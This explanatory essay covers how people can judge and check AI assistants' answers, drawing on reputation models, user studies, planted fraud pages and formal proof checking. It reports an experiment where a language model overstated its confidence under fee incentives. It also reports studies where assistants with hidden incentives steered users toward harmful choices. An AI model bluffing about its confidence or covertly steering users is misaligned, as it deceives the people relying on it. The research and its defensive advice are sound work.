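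Arghal and colleagues applied the idea to an AI agent that reports how confident it is and earns a fee whenever the user gives it the task. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she finds out whether it would succeed at a task only by giving it the task. They proved that always reporting honestly can't be a stable outcome in their two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by claiming high confidence on a hard task. The more honest the user thinks the agent is, the more readily she excuses a failure, and the more often the agent can overstate its confidence.

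When the researchers put a language model in the agent's position and told it the true odds, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They then gave it real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When asked directly, it was right on 86.8% of the answers in which it reported at least 90% confidence, but this fell to 74.0% under the game's incentives.

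The researchers also calculated that a user who took the bluffing model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Scepticism would recover less than a third of that loss, because once the model reports high confidence on easy and hard tasks alike, even a user who understands its habits well cannot use the reports to tell which tasks are hard. The user in these calculations was a mathematical rule and the incentive was part of the experiment, so the result shows what an operator might get by rewarding an assistant for every task it takes on, but not that commercial assistants bluff for revenue.

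### How well these models fit an AI assistant

In the models of Sobel and of Benabou and Laroque, the party that builds the reputation also decides when to lie. In the case of the employee's telephone number, the provider built the assistant's good record, but the lie comes from a fraudster who had no part in that work. Sobel's enemy has to earn credibility by giving true and useful advice, sometimes for a long time, whereas the fraudster uses the credibility the assistant already has. He has no reason to tell the truth when the stakes are small, and no reputation of his own to protect.

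An outsider who manipulates the system also has little to fear from exposure. In Sobel's model, a single lie ends the enemy's career because the listener never believes him again. But when a victim exposes one of the call centres that Globes described, its owners can publish another number, and the provider suffers most of the damage to trust. Other users may not even hear about it. The models therefore understate the risk from outsiders, who are not restrained by the threat of a lost reputation.

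Their account of stakes also needs changing. Sobel's enemy knows how much each decision matters and chooses his moment accordingly. A fraudster who plants a page months in advance can't see who will read the answer or what they will do with it, but he can choose a subject on which the stakes are usually high. The record that matters is therefore the one on the same subject and at similar stakes.

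Morris (1997) dropped the further assumption that a friendly adviser always tells the truth, and found that even a good adviser may lie in order to look good. In one of his examples, an investment adviser who cares only about her clients holds back a profitable recommendation because a dishonest adviser with shares to unload would have recommended the same thing. There is an outcome in which the good adviser tells the truth if the current decision matters enough, but no information gets through if it matters too little. A provider that does not want to seem bought by advertisers might likewise make its assistant reluctant to recommend an advertiser's product, even when that product is the best one. The assistant's answer would then be slanted even though nobody had attacked the system, and a user who took its reluctance as a sign of honesty would be misled.

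The models fit much better when the service's operator is the one slanting the answers. An operator deals with the same customers repeatedly, profits from their trust and would lose business if they caught it cheating. It may also see the whole conversation, including how much a customer plans to spend. A travel site with a secret deal with one hotel chain could answer honestly about weekend trips for years and favour the chain only when someone asks about a $10,000 holiday. Customers would see an excellent record, but nearly all of it would come from cheap weekend trips.

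## Judging an answer by reading it

A customer who asks that travel site about a $10,000 holiday can still notice the slant by reading the answer carefully. Most answers come with reasons, and a manipulated answer may contradict something the reader already knows. A telephone number gives a reader almost nothing to judge, though, because a fraudster's number looks like any other. To test how often people notice, researchers have given them deliberately wrong or slanted answers and recorded what they did next.

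### Following advice despite doubts

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people that they were testing a new security chatbot. The participants played new employees setting up a laptop to work from home, and asked the chatbot for help with five tasks: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on each participant's first three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. They varied the order of the tasks, so every task came with bad advice for some participants.

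Eight people followed all the bad advice they received, and four followed some of it. (That would make at least 20 tasks, but the paper counts only 16 of the 30 as completed with bad advice. It may have left out tasks that participants didn't consider finished.) Nobody reported suspecting a trick.

Many participants had doubts, though. The researchers classed them as distrusting the chatbot in 17 of 28 tasks with bad advice, compared with 8 of 42 tasks with good advice. Participants were most likely to doubt bad advice when they could judge it by common sense. Five of six people distrusted the bad advice about the screen lock, since the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked is obvious. But four of six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once. Extra protection sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't already know that a computer should run only one antivirus program at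 a time.

Doubt often didn't stop people from following the advice. One participant had never configured a firewall and had "little confidence" in the chatbot's instructions, but followed them anyway. Another opened two firewall ports on the chatbot's advice, then wrote that they would not trust a chatbot to help the average person secure a computer. Some participants, like Marcia Hannon, didn't know what else to do.

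Participants also judged the advice by whether the chatbot's directions through the Windows menus worked. One thought it wrong to disable the screen lock but rated the chatbot higher than before, apparently because it had correctly shown where to find the setting. Another lost all trust after trying to follow the firewall directions in the wrong program. Correct directions are a poor sign of good advice, since an attacker also wants the user to be able to follow them.

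With so few participants, the share who obeyed is very uncertain. They knew that researchers were watching, had written instructions to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice, and couldn't look anything up online. The experiment is good evidence that doubts alone may not protect someone who has no other source, but we can't infer from it how many employees would follow the same advice at work, where they could ask a colleague.

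### Telling wrong answers from right ones

In a larger experiment, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) compared wrong answers directly with right ones. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based the rating on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

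People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

People who recognised a mistake would probably have attributed their rating to their own knowledge, so the ratings based on explanations came largely from people who had no other way to judge the answer. This makes the near tie less surprising. Across all ratings, right answers scored nearly 0.4 points higher than wrong ones, though the difference varied a great deal by question.

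| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | about 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

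*Average trust on a scale from 1 to 7, from Fan and colleagues. The score for right answers to hard questions is calculated from the reported difference.*

People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. The paper's summary describes trust in wrong and right answers as nearly identical, but trust in wrong answers was more than a point lower in mathematics, politics and law. Readers did worst on health and business, where a wrong answer can do harm. Fan and colleagues suggest that people can follow an argument in mathematics, politics or law and notice when it fails, while in medicine or business an explanation can sound factual and authoritative without being true. Another possible reason is that the correct answer to a hard medical question can look odd to someone who doesn't know the subject.

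Some groups distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than others. People aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while those over 65, a small group, rated them 1.07 points lower. The difference was 0.19 for people without a degree and 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. People who began with strong trust in AI distinguished between the two better than most participants did, rating right answers 5.78 and wrong ones 4.61. The paper still counts them among the most vulnerable, because they gave wrong answers the highest scores of any trust group.

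The researchers removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the experiment, so these results apply to carefully selected falsehoods. A serious attacker could make the same selection, but a hurried one might not. The experiment also measured ratings rather than actions, and participants had nothing to lose by giving a wrong answer a 6. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final donation decisions were no different from those of people who had received no advice.

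### Choices after a conversation

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring actions by asking 233 people to choose between options. Each person considered three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, one harmful option exceeded the buyer's budget, another had subscription fees that would eventually exceed it, and the third was available only by pre-order and had few or no reviews.

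Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant running on GPT-4o, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options. A third group's assistant had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, urgency and guilt.

Participants shifted to a harmful option in 28.3% of purchase decisions with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the assistant that had a hidden incentive, and 59.6% with the one that also had the tactics. For personal problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The 28.3% comes from the paper's detailed results, where the percentages add up to 100. The abstract gives 35.8%.) These shifts include moves from one harmful option to another, so the assistant sometimes kept people from finding a good choice rather than talking them out of one.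 People with the neutral assistant moved towards the good option in 31.7% of purchase decisions, compared with about 5% for those whose assistant had a hidden incentive.

Only 23 of the 154 people whose assistant had the hidden incentive mentioned an ulterior motive afterwards. Among those discussing purchases, 13% did so when the assistant had only the incentive and 29% when it also had the tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers looked for suspicions in general comments rather than asking about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts they didn't mention. Still, between 76% and 87% of people in each of these groups called the assistant helpful.

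The purchase results are discouraging because participants could have spotted the harmful options from what was on the screen. The descriptions gave the prices, subscription terms and reviews, and comparing them with the stated budget would have ruled out at least one option. But nobody was spending real money, and the products had no brand names to recognise or look up. The assistant also knew each participant's personality test results, which a real shopping assistant might not. Sabour and colleagues show that a hidden incentive can redirect a choice without most people remarking on it, but the rates might be quite different in a real shop.

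### Looking for manipulative language

An assistant can manipulate a user without saying anything that sounds manipulative, such as creating false urgency or making the user feel guilty. For example, it can steer a shopper by describing one product's advantages at length and mentioning its price only briefly. The hidden incentive in that experiment worked just as well without the list of tactics.

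Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether manipulative language is associated with changes in people's opinions. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations the assistant had a harmful hidden incentive, in others a beneficial one, and in the rest none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting both increases and decreases.

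The researchers then had GPT-4o score each conversation using methods from earlier studies for detecting lies, manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relation to how far beliefs had moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the assistant had been, had a correlation of 0.137. That is unlikely to be chance in a sample this large, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in belief change.

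Asking AI models to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average, so they were hardly more accurate than assuming nobody had changed their mind.

These scores are still useful for their intended purpose, finding manipulative language. But a conversation can contain a lot of pressure without changing someone's beliefs, or sound reasonable and change them a lot. The scores came from a language model, so human readers might have done better or worse. Shen and colleagues also avoided high-stakes subjects and measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

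People can do poorly even when they know what to look for. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants examined doctors' notes after being warned that someone might have used AI to alter some of them. They caught 125 of 348 altered notes, or 35.9%, and only 45.1% of the notes they flagged were altered. With an overall accuracy of about 46%, these figures imply that they flagged genuine notes slightly more often than altered ones. Doctors' notes differ from chatbot answers, and readers can't ask a note questions, but the warning plainly didn't enable people to tell altered notes from genuine ones. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a more specific warning, which points out manipulative tactics during the conversation.

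### Learning from a run of bad answers

Reading many bad answers from the same assistant may not teach people to be careful. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, but average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions. Each rating depended mainly on the current answer and hardly at all on the previous one. By the end, 10.1% of participants had gone from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, and 10.9% had moved the other way.

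Trust did fall much further among people who seemed to have noticed the wrong answers. After ten in a row, they rated the next answer only about 2 on average. The paper interprets this as repeated attacks wearing trust away. But a wrong answer counted as noticed whenever someone rated it 3 or lower, and people who distrust nearly everything are the most likely to do that ten times in a row. Their next rating would probably have been low anyway.

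In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people learn from an adviser's record. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. For some students, the adviser was right in all of the first four discussions, and for others it was wrong in all four. After each discussion, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students it had advised correctly and 61% of those it had misled.

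A second experiment left out the feedback, and the adviser's record then made almost no difference. The adviser persuaded 90% of the students when it had been right every time and 89% when it had been wrong every time. In both experiments, the students were unsure about the fifth question, which may have made them easy to persuade. A third experiment, with 420 students, therefore ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, 67% gave up the correct answer if the adviser had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. A user who never finds out which of an assistant's answers were wrong may therefore learn very little about its reliability, even after using it for a year.

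After the second experiment, the students estimated that the adviser that was always wrong had made more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they had followed both equally often. As with the security chatbot, people who were suspicious didn't necessarily act differently.

The students' own knowledge did help. In the first discussions, about questions the students felt sure of, the adviser persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. This fits the finding by Fan and colleagues that people rated wrong answers lower when they relied on what they already knew. But the protection was limited, because the adviser still persuaded more than half of the students who were confidently right to accept a wrong answer.

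Even students who got feedback couldn't tell why the adviser was so often wrong. When they rated how likely each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave honest mistakes 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9.

Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong and told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Ordinary assistants may argue less forcefully. The adviser was also more persuasive in conversation. In the third experiment, it persuaded 42% of students that way but only 17% when it simply stated its answer, even though the conversation gave students no more evidence about its honesty.

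### Citations, tone and flattery

A reader who doesn't know the subject has to judge an answer by how it is presented. Citations are useful to a reader who follows them, but their presence alone shows very little. Fan and colleagues found that explanations citing studies or statistics raised trust in almost every subject. They ranked the styles of explanation by how much more people trusted wrong answers than right ones. Four of the ten most misleading styles included citations or statistics, and none of the ten least misleading did. The most misleading style combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and people trusted its wrong answers 0.91 points more than its right ones.

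The evidence about tone is weaker. Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are most persuasive when they sound like a neutral expert, and a neutral tone did earn more trust than flattery or sympathy in most subjects. But six of the ten most misleading styles and six of the ten least misleading had a neutral tone. The effect of tone seems to depend on the kind of support the answer gives. A neutral tone helped a citation more than it helped a formal proof. Formal proofs appeared in all ten of the least misleading styles and probably meant little to most readers.

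The studies disagree about flattery. It usually lowered trust in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, but Jones and colleagues found that flattering the student was the adviser's strategy most closely associated with success. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated the more sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative. One difference is that Fan and colleagues put the compliment into a single written explanation, where it may have looked out of place, while the other two studies used conversations. People may dislike flattery in a written explanation and still like someone who agrees with them. A reader therefore shouldn't take a lack of flattery as a sign of honesty, or expect to notice flattery when it works.

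### When the assistant says how sure it is

Some assistants state how confident they are in an answer, for example 90%. This figure can mislead a reader who can't judge the answer itself, because an operator's incentives can distort it and an outsider can alter it. Arghal and colleagues found that their model overstated its chances in order to win tasks. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) made small changes to questions and instructions that were meant to preserve the meaning, and found that the models' stated confidence fell by up to 30% on average in the worst cases. Two of the methods lowered it by about 6 and 8 percentage points across all the settings tested. Many of the answers also changed, and most of the usual defences didn't help or made things worse.

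The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both old models by 2026, so current ones may be steadier. The attacks only lowered confidence, while a fraudster would normally want to raise it. Lowering it could still help someone who wants a genuine answer to look doubtful. Typing mistakes were among the changes that worked, so a user might also get a different confidence figure by misspelling a word.

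If several planted pages give the same false support phone number, the assistant may report high confidence because its sources agree. A fraudster may therefore not need to tamper with the confidence figure itself.

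## Choosing checks that are worth their cost

The employee can't tell from the answer alone whether the number was planted, so they have to look for evidence elsewhere. Nobody has time to check everything an assistant writes. A check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time it takes.

### The rule applied to a telephone number

Suppose the employee can look the number up on the supplier's own website for $1 worth of time, and that this catches 80% of wrong numbers. It misses some because the site may be out of date, or because the employee may land on a convincing copy. With the illustrative costs used earlier, $5 for an ordinary wrong number and $500 for a planted one, the check saves:

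saving = x(1 − m)(1 − a)E + y·m(1 − b)F

Here x is the share of ordinary errors the check catches, and y is the share of planted falsehoods it catches. Both are 0.8 for the website. If nobody is manipulating the answers, the expected loss is 25 cents and the check saves 20 cents of it, so it isn't worth paying $1 for. If 2% of answers are manipulated, the expected loss is about $9.25 and the check saves about $7.40.

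The check breaks even when about one answer in 450 is manipulated. If an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that fraudsters are targeting this supplier, and that 5% of the answers would then be false, the chance of a false answer is one in 400, which is enough to justify the check. The employee therefore needs only a rough idea of whether the risk is above or below the break-even rate.

For a call about opening hours, where a planted number would cost only $10, the same check saves about 34 cents, so it isn't worth doing. The rule also limits how many checks are worth doing. After the website check, about $1.85 of the expected loss remains. Another $1 check that caught 80% of what the website missed would save $1.48 and just pay for itself, but a third like it would save only 30 cents.

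The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the website lists a different department's number, the employee may reject a correct answer. If this happened with one correct number in 20 and cost $5 each time, the check would be worth about 23 cents less.

In this example, though, an employee who has opened the supplier's website already has the number and no longer needs the assistant. When a simple fact has an obvious source, checking the answer takes about as much effort as finding it, so it may make more sense not to ask the assistant. An assistant saves more time when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a clause somewhere in a 200-page contract.

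### Checks that fail together

Asking a second assistant is quicker than finding the website. Suppose it catches 80% of ordinary errors, because it mostly makes different mistakes, but only 10% of planted numbers, because it usually reads the same planted page. At a prevalence of 2%, it saves about $1.10, with 20 cents coming from ordinary errors and 90 cents from manipulation. The other $8.10 of the loss from manipulation remains.

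The second assistant catches about 61% of the wrong numbers but prevents only 12% of the expected loss, because the wrong numbers it misses are mostly the expensive ones. Even if asking it cost only 10 cents, the employee would come out about $1 ahead, compared with $6.40 for the website after paying for the check. Asking the second assistant does harm if the employee then skips the website because the two answers match.

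The website is an independent check only if the employee reaches it by a route the same manipulation could not have altered, such as the address on an invoice the company has already paid. A link in the assistant's answer or a fresh web search might lead to the fraudster's copy of the site.

Independence also depends on where the manipulation happened and whether the same person could have altered both answers. A second assistant is a poor check on a planted web page because it may read the same page. It's a good check on a false note in the first assistant's memory, which it has never read, and a reasonable one on an operator's secret instructions if it runs in another company's service.

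### Five common checks

The ranking below applies to factual answers when the main worry is that an attacker has planted a page. It is based on how each check works, because nobody has tested all five against the same attacks.

| Check | Usual cost | Against a planted web page | Against a slant inside one service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the primary source** by a separate route | A few minutes | Strong | Strong | Many claims have no single source |
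| **Testing the result** | Seconds to days | Strong if a false answer fails visibly | Strong for facts, weak for recommendations | The test may be the dangerous step |
| **Asking an expert** | A fee or a delay | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | The expert may have asked an assistant, or may have an interest |
| **Opening the citation** | Under a minute | Shows where the claim came from | Weak, since the service chose the source | A convincing page may be the planted one |
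| **Asking another model** | Under a minute | Weak if it reads the same pages | Fairly strong | Agreement is too reassuring |

Opening the citation is one of the weaker ways to confirm an answer, but it takes so little effort that it is often worth doing. When Claude made a false claim about *Le Point*, one click would have revealed the Pravda page behind it, and a search of the magazine's own site would have settled the matter. Opening the citation is most useful when it exposes a bad source. A respectable-looking page proves much less, because a fraudster can make one.

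Asking another model comes last because people tend to let its answer settle the question. One man did this when Meta's chatbot reassured him about a scammer's phone number.

Testing the result varies in usefulness more than the other checks do. It works very well for a spreadsheet formula, which the user can try on figures with a known total. Testing the support number means ringing it, and the person who answers will say it is genuine whether or not it is. Testing a recommended boiler takes years and would not reveal whether someone secretly paid for the recommendation.

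An expert is worth the fee mainly when the stakes are high. At a prevalence of 2%, even a perfect check on the telephone number could save at most $9.25, so a $50 consultation would cost more than it saved. But $50 is a small fee when a wrong answer about a drug interaction could put someone in hospital.

### Answers that anyone can verify

Some answers contain everything needed to check them, so their source hardly matters. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a function built from polynomials can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the function stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge's function fits into a single post on X. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends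 several input points to the same output point, so it cannot be reversed.

Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm both facts. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed them with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the function, but these checks don't depend on the honesty of whoever produced it.

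The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is harder to check by hand. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges needed to get between its two farthest-apart corners. The conjecture was that the diameter of every polytope is at most a single polynomial in its number of dimensions and number of flat sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes how OpenAI disproved it on 24 November 2026. He had posed the problem for a public collaboration among mathematicians in 2010.

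In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who works on optimisation, reports an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the proof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, so nobody can check the result by building the polytope and counting its edges. She accepts the result without having looked at the proof because it comes with a certificate from Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle. The prover writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. Fluent writing and a good reputation don't help a dishonest prover, because the kernel checks only the steps.

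A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would never accept a proof of it. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous because it can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

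For the Hirsch disproof, the formal statement must be that for every polynomial there is a polytope whose diameter exceeds it. If "every" were replaced with "some", the statement would be trivially true, because the polynomial could be the one that always equals zero. Lean would still certify a correct proof of that statement, though it would establish almost nothing. The reader also has to check that the definitions of polytope, side and diameter are the usual ones.

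Mismatches between a paper's main theorem and its Lean code are common enough to matter. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, so this was not deception. But a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

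Reading the statement can take a lot of work. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the same author needed to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it. He ran the code in an isolated environment because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

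Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanied. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, as long as it states the theorem correctly. They also prove that no computer can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, though a mathematician can still compare a particular formal theorem with its written version.

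Finally, the checker can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separate checker by a different programmer. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Lean's kernel failed to check one expression, and an old version of Nanoda checked it but wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

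In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) concluded that second checkers are of little use because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. He compared them to a spare car towed on a trailer that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that Nanoda, a second checker, caught every one. This answers most of Paulson's objection, though these mistakes turned up in a deliberate search rather than in a published proof.

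Lean's developers have since made the checks more independent. De Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean comes with four additional kernels and that a single command runs a proof through all of them. One kernel has a formal proof of its own consistency, and another is a translation of it into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's tools is unlikely to affect both. A false proof would now have to pass all of the kernels. The second assistant doesn't offer this protection, because a single page planted by a fraudster can mislead both assistants.

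### Doing the work, delegating it or checking it

Most everyday answers come without a certificate, and people differ widely in how well they spot mistakes. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system without checking the result, or hand it over and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. More effort spent checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

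With their default numbers, the worker gains 8 units from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. She gets the task right 75% of the time, and the AI gets it right 65% of the time with no effort from her. Doing it herself is worth 4.5 units (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6) minus her effort, measured in the same units, while delegating without checking is worth 3.1. If she can't spot the AI's errors well enough to make checking worthwhile, she does the task herself as long as her effort is below 1.4 units.

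When the cost rises from 1.39 to 1.41, she switches to handing over every task and checking none, and the share of correct results drops from 75% to 65%. Her own position hardly changes, but the value of her work to her employer falls from about 7.1 to 4.9. The employer gains 14 from a correct result, loses 12 from a wrong one and bears 30% of her effort costs. She switches because she doesn't bear the full loss from a wrong result, not because she has made a mistake or is biased in favour of machines.

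In the model, the worker delegates all her tasks or none, because each one she hands over changes her payoff by the same amount. Her checking effort can also jump. With an effort cost of 1, a worker who slowly gets better at spotting errors does every task herself until her skill reaches a threshold, then delegates everything. Her checking effort goes from zero to about three-quarters of the maximum. Just past the threshold she is still a mediocre checker, so her results drop slightly, from 75% correct to 74%. A worker who catches about 60% of the AI's errors gets 81% correct, more than she or the AI could alone.

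A more accurate AI can also make results worse. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the poor checker delegates whenever her effort costs more than 0.7. At a cost of 1, she used to do the work herself and got 75% right, but now she accepts the AI's answers, of which 70% are right.

The abruptness comes partly from assuming that tasks are alike. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the amount delegated, workers handed over some tasks and kept others, and the change became smoother. Workers still overdelegated, and did so more when they overestimated the AI's accuracy, as people do when they unknowingly use a compromised system.

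They also fitted the model to data from one clinician reading 38 X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases (44.7%) when working alone and in 15 (39.5%) with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14 (36.8%). The AI's help cut the time per case by about a third. In the fitted model, most of the remaining time went on checking, which caught only 9% of the AI's errors. These case counts are too small to test the model, so they only illustrate it.

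This model assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the worker. But if someone has planted a telephone number, studying the answer more closely catches no more fraud, so a worker with no other check should either look the number up without the assistant or accept the risk.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of having a machine do a task, while the cost of verifying the work depends on human time and experience. Eventually, the amount of useful work is limited by how much of it people can check. Their formula for the cost of verification is:

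cost to verify = wage × time until the truth appears ÷ experience

Finding out whether an answer was right can take milliseconds, as when a program fails to compile, or years, as when an investor backs a company. People notice a dead support line at once but may not notice a fraudulent charge until the next statement. Experts can judge sooner because they can foresee how something will turn out, but they also charge more. An expert who checks twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour makes each check 50% more expensive.

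Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They expect companies to use AI for this work anyway, because the companies save money and other people bear much of the harm. If a company pays nothing for failures it did not check for, its spending on verification falls towards the minimum. Fraud through planted support numbers fits this pattern, because the caller loses money and the assistant's provider usually doesn't.

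People who can check AI answers may become scarce, because junior staff learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work, and companies are handing that work to machines. AI systems could check each other, but similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them creates false confidence.

The argument depends on verification continuing to require human time, and Lean is a partial counterexample. De Moura reports that one of the new kernels checks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds. But people still have to read the statements being proved, and few subjects outside mathematics and software have anything like Lean. The prediction seems most plausible for advice, where people find out late or never whether it was right.

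In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) proposes that authors publish a map of their claims and evidence alongside the text of a scientific paper. Without one, every reader who wants to verify the paper has to work out again how the evidence supports each claim, which the author has already done. Any organisation can avoid repeated work in the same way, for example by keeping a shared list of checked telephone numbers. If staff look up supplier numbers 1,000 times a year and make the $1 check each time, the company spends $1,000. Checking 100 suppliers once for the list, at $2 each, costs $200. The list then becomes worth attacking, so the company should limit who can edit it.

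### Why random checks do not stop a fraudster

An organisation that can't afford to check every answer might check some at random, as tax offices do with returns. Huang and colleagues mention economic research on how institutions can use costly inspections to deter misreporting. The basic model is an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to inspect.

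Take the travel site with a secret deal to favour one hotel chain. Suppose it earns G = $50 from each slanted recommendation and would lose P = $950 in future business if a customer exposed it. Cheating stops paying when the chance of exposure reaches:

G / (G + P) = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

If a check exposes a slanted recommendation 80% of the time, customers need to check only about one recommendation in 16.

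Customers may not keep that up. If the site is honest, their checks find nothing, so they have no reason to continue. Suppose a check costs a customer $2 and a slanted recommendation costs $100. Checking then pays only if at least 2.5% of recommendations are slanted (2 ÷ (0.8 × 100)). Without outside intervention, the site and its customers settle at that point, with one recommendation in 40 slanted and one in 16 checked. Doubling everything the site has to lose would halve the amount of checking but leave the share of slanted recommendations unchanged. Regulators or consumer groups can do better by committing to a fixed rate of checks, even when the checks keep finding nothing.

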